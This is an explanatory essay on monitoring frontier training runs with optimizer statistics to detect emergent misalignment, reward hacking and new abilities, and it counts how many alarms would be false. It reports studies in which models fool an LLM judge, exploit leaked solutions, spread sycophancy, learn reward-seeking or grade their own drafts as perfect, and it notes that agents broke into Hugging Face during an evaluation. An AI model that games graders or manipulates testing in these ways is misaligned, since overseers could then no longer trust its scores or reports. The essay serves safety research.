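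This could explain the low norms in Rao and colleagues' safe phase, if that curve comes from the original, longer answers. They suggest instead that the model resists misalignment and so needs larger updates to learn risky advice. Comparing the norms on answers of equal length would help decide between the two explanations.

Batch size and learning rate have similar effects. A larger batch shortens the typical gradient, just as it lowers $v$. In the one-weight basin used to explain critical slowing down, the typical size of the full gradient is

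$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta a}{2-\eta a}},$$

so a tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks it about threefold. Neither change requires any difference in how the model behaves.

### A control with unfamiliar but harmless data

To separate misalignment from these other causes, researchers need to fine-tune a second copy of the model on data that are equally unfamiliar but harmless. The two datasets should match in answer length, number of examples and, most importantly, the model's loss on them before fine-tuning. Both runs should also use the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. If the norm spikes equally in both runs, the cause is the unfamiliar data. Only a difference between the runs could be a sign of misalignment.

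Schreiber and Goldstein already use this design to measure behaviour. They define emergent misalignment as the difference between the copies trained on insecure and secure code, which removes the damage that any fine-tuning can do. They don't report gradient norms, but the same subtraction would work for those too. Rao and colleagues' paired financial answers are another good starting point, although safe advice is probably closer than risky advice to what an ordinary model already produces.

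The harmless copy needs its own behavioural tests, because harmless data can also change how a model behaves. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, which caused some broad misalignment. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled from near zero to as much as 86%. Without these tests, a researcher could mistake a correct alarm on the harmless copy for a false one.

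A second useful experiment would raise the share of risky data gradually, from 0% to 100% over several hundred steps. No abrupt switch in the data could then cause a spike, so any sudden rise in the gradient norm would be more informative.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the intended task. Here the gradient norm does change at the right time.

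In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. The Qwen model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Its judged score rose while its true accuracy fell. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, with no reported lead time.

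Training with a penalty on the gradient norm gave a final accuracy of 41%, compared with 21% without any penalty and only 24% with a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. The norm may well be connected to the cause of the hacking, since limiting how much the model changes probably doesn't explain the benefit.

That still doesn't make it an early warning. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and one weight sets the share $p$ of answers that use the hack, as before. The expected reward is $p$, and its gradient is

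$$\frac{dp}{dw} = p(1-p).$$

The gradient peaks when half of the answers are hacks. When 1% are hacks, it is only 4% of its peak. It reaches half its peak when about 15% are hacks, and by then anyone reading 20 answers would expect to find three hacks.

False alarms are also easy to produce. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues regularly replaced the reference model used by the standard penalty with the current model. The gradient norm spiked after each replacement and then fell, even though the replacements improved the final model. They also warn that a flawed reward could have a flat but wrong optimum, where a low norm would be falsely reassuring, though they didn't observe this.

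Practitioners use the gradient norm as a warning of instability. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) writes that gradient spikes come before blow-ups and that training dashboards usually give 30 to 100 steps of notice. This is a rule of thumb, and the handbook doesn't count false alarms. For reward hacking, Verma instead recommends watching how far the model has moved from its reference and whether an independent judge's score is falling.

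### The direction of the gradient

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the gradient with its direction in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, using one gradient for each answer. In their mathematics experiment, the prompt contained a disguised copy of the solution. At step 5, the average norm was 0.23 for hacked answers and 0.24 for honest ones, with a spread of more than 0.1 in each group, so the norm did not separate the two groups.

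The gradient's direction worked much better. Wang, Pham and colleagues compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers, scaled it to unit length and sorted the answers into two clusters. A language model then inspected 16 answers from each cluster to identify the one containing the hacks. This method scored 0.77 at step 5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hacking took over at around step 20, so a developer would have had about 15 steps to intervene. But the method detects hacks that the model is already producing, so it gives an early detection of the change, not a forecast.

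Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track a chosen trait, such as agreeing with a user's wrong hint. If $s$ is an answer's trait score and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability, the average trait level changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

For example, if 10% of answers have the trait and an update makes each of them 5% more likely, the covariance is 0.005 and the share rises to 10.5%. The sum of these changes closely matched the growth in sycophancy in a small Qwen model. But computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, and computing $s$ requires a test for the trait, so the formula explains a change that a developer could also measure directly.

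Theory gives some reason to hope that the gradient's direction could provide more warning than its norm. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses fine-tuning whose first gradients avoid the few directions on which a model's safety depends. Under its assumptions, curvature then bends the path towards those directions. The drift grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If both grow at exactly those rates, halfway to a given point in training the drift is a quarter of its size at that point and the damage is a sixteenth. A monitor that measured movement along those directions could detect the drift first, while the norm of the whole gradient might not reveal it.

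Such a monitor requires the directions in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Fierro and Roger, who detected emergent misalignment during training by comparing weight updates with a known misalignment direction, so far only in models with about 7 billion parameters. Finding such a direction requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, so this approach has the same main limitation as the heat capacity's probe examples.

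## What monitoring a frontier training run would require

A frontier training run produces a developer's most capable model, and no optimizer-side signal has yet reliably warned of a new ability in a model of that size. An unreliable signal can still be useful, depending on how the developer responds to it. Saving an extra checkpoint is quick, so the developer can tolerate many false alarms. Running extra tests takes more effort, and pausing the run leaves thousands of processors idle, so a pause requires a much more reliable signal.

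### What developers do during training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, and it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

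OpenAI's new monitoring system uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token the model generates. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

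This system is for models that act, and OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. During pre-training, a model only predicts text, so it takes no actions to inspect. An optimizer-side alarm would fit best there, as a low-compute first stage that developers use to decide when to run fuller tests. The 30-minute rule would work poorly for this alarm, because a jump in the gradient noise scale comes with no text that staff could read and dismiss.

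It is harder to establish how often developers test unfinished models. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment may occur throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, which only works if someone tests the model before it is finished. The company's August post does not give the interval between capability tests.

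Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that it is too early to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* gives an interval of three to six months between published reports, but developers may test much more often. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development activity and have AI search them for problems, including training processes that conflict with the principles it has published for its models. Optimizer statistics would fit well in these logs.

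### The cost at scale

Adam's moments take no extra compute, but storing full copies of them would take a lot of space. For a model with 375 billion parameters, the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, $m$ and $v$ fill 3 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Copies from every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run would fill 3,000 terabytes. A developer would therefore log summaries for each weight matrix, such as the median $\sqrt v$ and the share of weights whose $\sqrt v$ is below $\epsilon$. Measuring the noise scale also takes little extra compute when many machines train in parallel.

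Curvature is the expensive one. Bai and colleagues, whose largest model had 187 million parameters, consider it demanding to track in models much larger than that. The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes it. Researchers instead use Hessian-vector products, which give the change in the gradient when the weights move slightly in a chosen direction. Multiplying a vector by the Hessian over and over turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature. If $\alpha_k$ is the angle still separating them after $k$ products, then

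$$\tan\alpha_k \le \rho^k\tan\alpha_0,$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest.

The number of products needed depends heavily on the starting vector. In a billion dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the direction of interest, with $\tan\alpha_0$ around 32,000. With $\rho = 0.9$, reducing that to 0.1 can take about 120 products. Ramasinghe and colleagues start from the answer at the previous training step. If $\tan\alpha_0$ is then only 0.15, four products are enough, consistent with their report of needing fewer than five per step.

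Even so, tracking curvature on the full batch at every step would take nearly seven times as much compute as the training itself. Each product takes about as much compute as two backward passes, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward pass. Five products therefore take about as much as 20 forward passes, while an ordinary training step takes as much as three. Using 1% of the batch would cut the overhead to about 7% but make the estimate noisier. Measuring on the full batch every 100 steps would save as much, but the sharpest direction would have longer to drift between measurements.

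The method's guarantee assumes a clear gap between the two largest eigenvalues. That gap closes when a new sharp direction overtakes the old one, and the previous estimate may have almost no component along the new direction. The method could therefore be slowest to respond to the kind of change it is supposed to detect.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a developer divides a 90-day run into 1,000 windows of just over two hours each, and five of them contain a real precursor of an important change. A detector catches 90% of precursors and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other windows. The expected number of alarms is

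$$5\times0.9 + 995\times0.05 = 4.5 + 49.75 \approx 54.$$

The developer would get an alarm about every 40 hours, and 92% of these alarms would be false. Both figures depend heavily on the false alarm rate, because quiet windows are much more common than windows that precede a reorganization.

| False alarm rate per window | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 54 | 8% |
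| 1% | 10 | 14 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 or 6 | 82% |

Even with the worst of these detectors, a window with an alarm has an 8% chance of containing a precursor, compared with 0.5% for a window picked at random. That would justify saving a checkpoint or running more tests. But pausing for a day after every alarm would add 54 days to a 90-day run, about 50 of them because of false alarms.

If two detectors' errors were independent, requiring both to agree would catch 81% of precursors and give false alarms in only 0.25% of quiet windows, so about four of the six or seven alarms would be real. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because one change in the learning rate or batch size can move several of these quantities at once.

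A low false alarm rate is also hard to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 quiet windows with no false alarms, or three runs like this one. A high hit rate is even harder to prove, because real precursors are rare. A detector that caught all five in one run could still have a true hit rate of only 55%.

### One new circuit among many changes

The gradient norm of a whole model can miss a single new circuit, as whole-model curvature missed individual abilities in Pythia. Suppose the gradient consists of 1,000 perpendicular parts of equal length, one for each thing the model is learning, and a forming circuit doubles the length of its part. The squared norm rises from 1,000 units to 1,003, so the norm rises by 0.15%. If the norm varies randomly by 5% from step to step, an observer has to average over about 4,400 steps before a rise that small is twice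 the standard error, and would miss a warning with a shorter lead.

Separate statistics for each layer would help if the circuit sits in one layer. With 100 layers and ten parts in each, that layer's norm rises by 14%, nearly three times the random variation. But if each layer has an independent 5% false alarm rate, at least one alarm goes off in more than 99% of windows. Keeping the overall rate at 5% means allowing each layer only about 0.05%. The 14% rise would still pass that stricter test after a few steps of averaging. If the same change is spread evenly over all 100 layers, each layer's norm again rises by only 0.15%.

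A developer could instead measure a signal separately for each task or trait. That avoids dilution, but someone has to choose the tasks or traits first. This also applies to traits that the reward doesn't target, which Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring throughout reinforcement learning.

Scoring a model's internal activity, which might reveal a trait before it shows in the answers, brings another difficulty. The full version of their equation for the change in a trait's average level $T$ has two terms:

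$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

As before, $s$ is an answer's trait score and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. The second term covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for a trait scored from the text alone, such as flattery, because the text of the answer doesn't change. A score taken from the model's internals can change because the model has started to represent the trait differently. Soubki and colleagues kept this term at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured. A frontier run normally trains every layer, so an internal measure may stop tracking its trait just when the model reorganizes.

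### Why an alarm doesn't identify danger

Whether an ability is dangerous depends on what people could do with it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Optimizer statistics don't measure these uses. The optimizer adjusts weights to reduce a loss in the same way whether the text is about pesticides or nerve agents, so the statistics could look alike in both cases.

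Some dangerous changes may also be gradual. Another of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating research. A developer could cross that threshold through steady improvement over several generations of models, which an alarm for sudden changes within one run would not detect.

Even the direction in which a signal moves can be uninformative. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives an example from a small simulated world, in which an agent looks for cheese that is often in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

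The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, but in the grokking networks that Cullen and colleagues studied, the LLC fell as the networks generalized. A developer who saw the LLC move would therefore have to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether it had improved. This matters because in the middle stage of the cheese experiment, the agent heads for the usual place and does well in many episodes for the wrong reason.

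### Calibrating an alarm on smaller runs

No developer can train a frontier model dozens of times to set an alarm threshold. Developers could use smaller trial runs instead, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that a few such runs can be misleading.

The paper's main language-model experiment used Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, with the last attention layer and the output layer reset to random values. Training then continued on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model was already reliable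 at 10%.

Suppose an ability appears in 20% of trial runs but would almost certainly appear in the full-sized model. A developer who did five trial runs would miss it 33% of the time, and would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A threshold set using only the runs where the ability appeared would also rest on very few examples.

Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds make a nearly ideal test of an alarm when only one of them acquires an ability. The grokking studies often had to create their controls by changing the weight decay, which can itself change the signal. A developer could choose a model size at which about half of the runs acquire the ability, record the optimizer statistics in all of them, and count how often the alarm goes off in the runs that don't acquire it.

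This works only for abilities that the small model can sometimes learn. In another of the paper's experiments, transformers trained to add numbers were tested on longer sums than any in their training data. Only networks with at least three layers produced highly successful runs, so an observer would have learned little about the transition by training more two-layer networks. The abilities that worry developers most are often those that no smaller model has. A large model can also learn an ability too early for any warning, even when a small model takes thousands of steps to learn it, as with Billa's easy tasks.

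### Traits that spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a trait can spread because it happens to accompany high scores. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a simple simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality, and the researchers gave some answers a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and it could not spread if no answer had it.

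A developer could therefore predict whether a trait will become more common by scoring the first batches of answers for it and checking whether the answers that have it earn higher rewards. Unlike the gradient norm, this method measures the cause of the change directly, but the developer must again choose a trait to look for. It could also fail if the trait is too rare to appear in those batches.

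*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very unlikely.

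A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of every strategy it rewards by 1.01. Each task has a trick that works only on that task. A general reward-seeking strategy works on every task but starts out 10,000 times less likely than each trick. After 2,000 steps on a single task, the trick and the general strategy have grown by the same factor, so the general strategy is still 10,000 times less likely. If the steps are divided equally between two tasks, each trick grows for only 1,000 steps while the general strategy grows for all 2,000, so it ends up about twice as likely as either trick. With ten tasks, it ends up about 6,000 times as likely as each trick. Real growth would slow once most answers earned the reward, but the general strategy would still have an advantage because it works on every task.

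In this example, the general strategy grows steadily from the first step, so its eventual dominance has no sudden cause that an alarm could detect. A developer who could measure the strategy's odds at two checkpoints could extrapolate to predict when it will take over. The number of different tasks, which the developer chooses before training, would also be a useful predictor.

The weights may follow a fairly simple path too. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found across 13 models that the dominant part of the weight change evolves linearly during reinforcement learning. Extrapolating this part from a short early stretch sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A departure from the line could in principle serve as an alarm, but it could miss an unwanted trait that grows along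 the line or within the part of the change that the extrapolation leaves out.

Results from one training setup may not carry over to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, were more likely to follow their grader when it conflicted with users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

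Random seeds can also matter a lot. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times and let it grade its own answers. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, but some models claimed human-like feelings, while another learned to declare that its draft deserved full marks. Letting a model choose its own reward probably exaggerates the differences. Still, a developer who calibrated an alarm on two or three such runs would see only a small part of the range of possible outcomes.

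### More logging or more testing

Simple automated tests use little compute compared with a frontier run, which weakens the main practical argument for an alarm, that it would save tests. Suppose a model generates 10 million tokens of test answers in each of the 1,000 windows. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text, so these tests use as much compute as training on 3.3 billion tokens. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.03% of the compute. Generation uses hardware less efficiently, but even a tenfold difference would raise the figure only to 0.3%. The developer could test in every window and wouldn't need an alarm to choose among them.

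An alarm makes more sense for slow tests, such as long tasks with tools or examinations by human experts. If the developer can run only 54 of these, it could space them evenly, one every 40 hours, instead of following the alarm. An ability that lasts will still be there at the next scheduled test, so the developer would find it about 20 hours after it appears, on average. The hypothetical detector would find most of the changes sooner but miss one in ten, so a developer with an alarm would still need scheduled tests.

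Tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. When unfinished models are tested, a change of format can also look like a new ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the lower group of runs scored near zero because of the answer format, regardless of what the models had learned.

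These are good reasons to want a signal that doesn't depend on a test, but they don't show that optimizer statistics provide one. There is no evidence that the gradient norm or the second moment would have revealed the failures OpenAI found. Better tests would have a clearer benefit, and OpenAI built new ones from those failures. For now, a developer with a fixed budget should spend most of it on frequent and varied tests.

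Quantities that take little compute and storage to log are still worth recording, because nobody can recover the full record after the run. If testers later find an unwanted ability, the developer can search saved checkpoints for when it appeared, then check whether anything in the optimizer changed first. The log should include the learning rate, batch size and data mixture at every step, since changes in any of them can cause false alarms. It should also cover the runs and stretches of training in which nothing important happened, because developers need them to estimate the false alarm rate.
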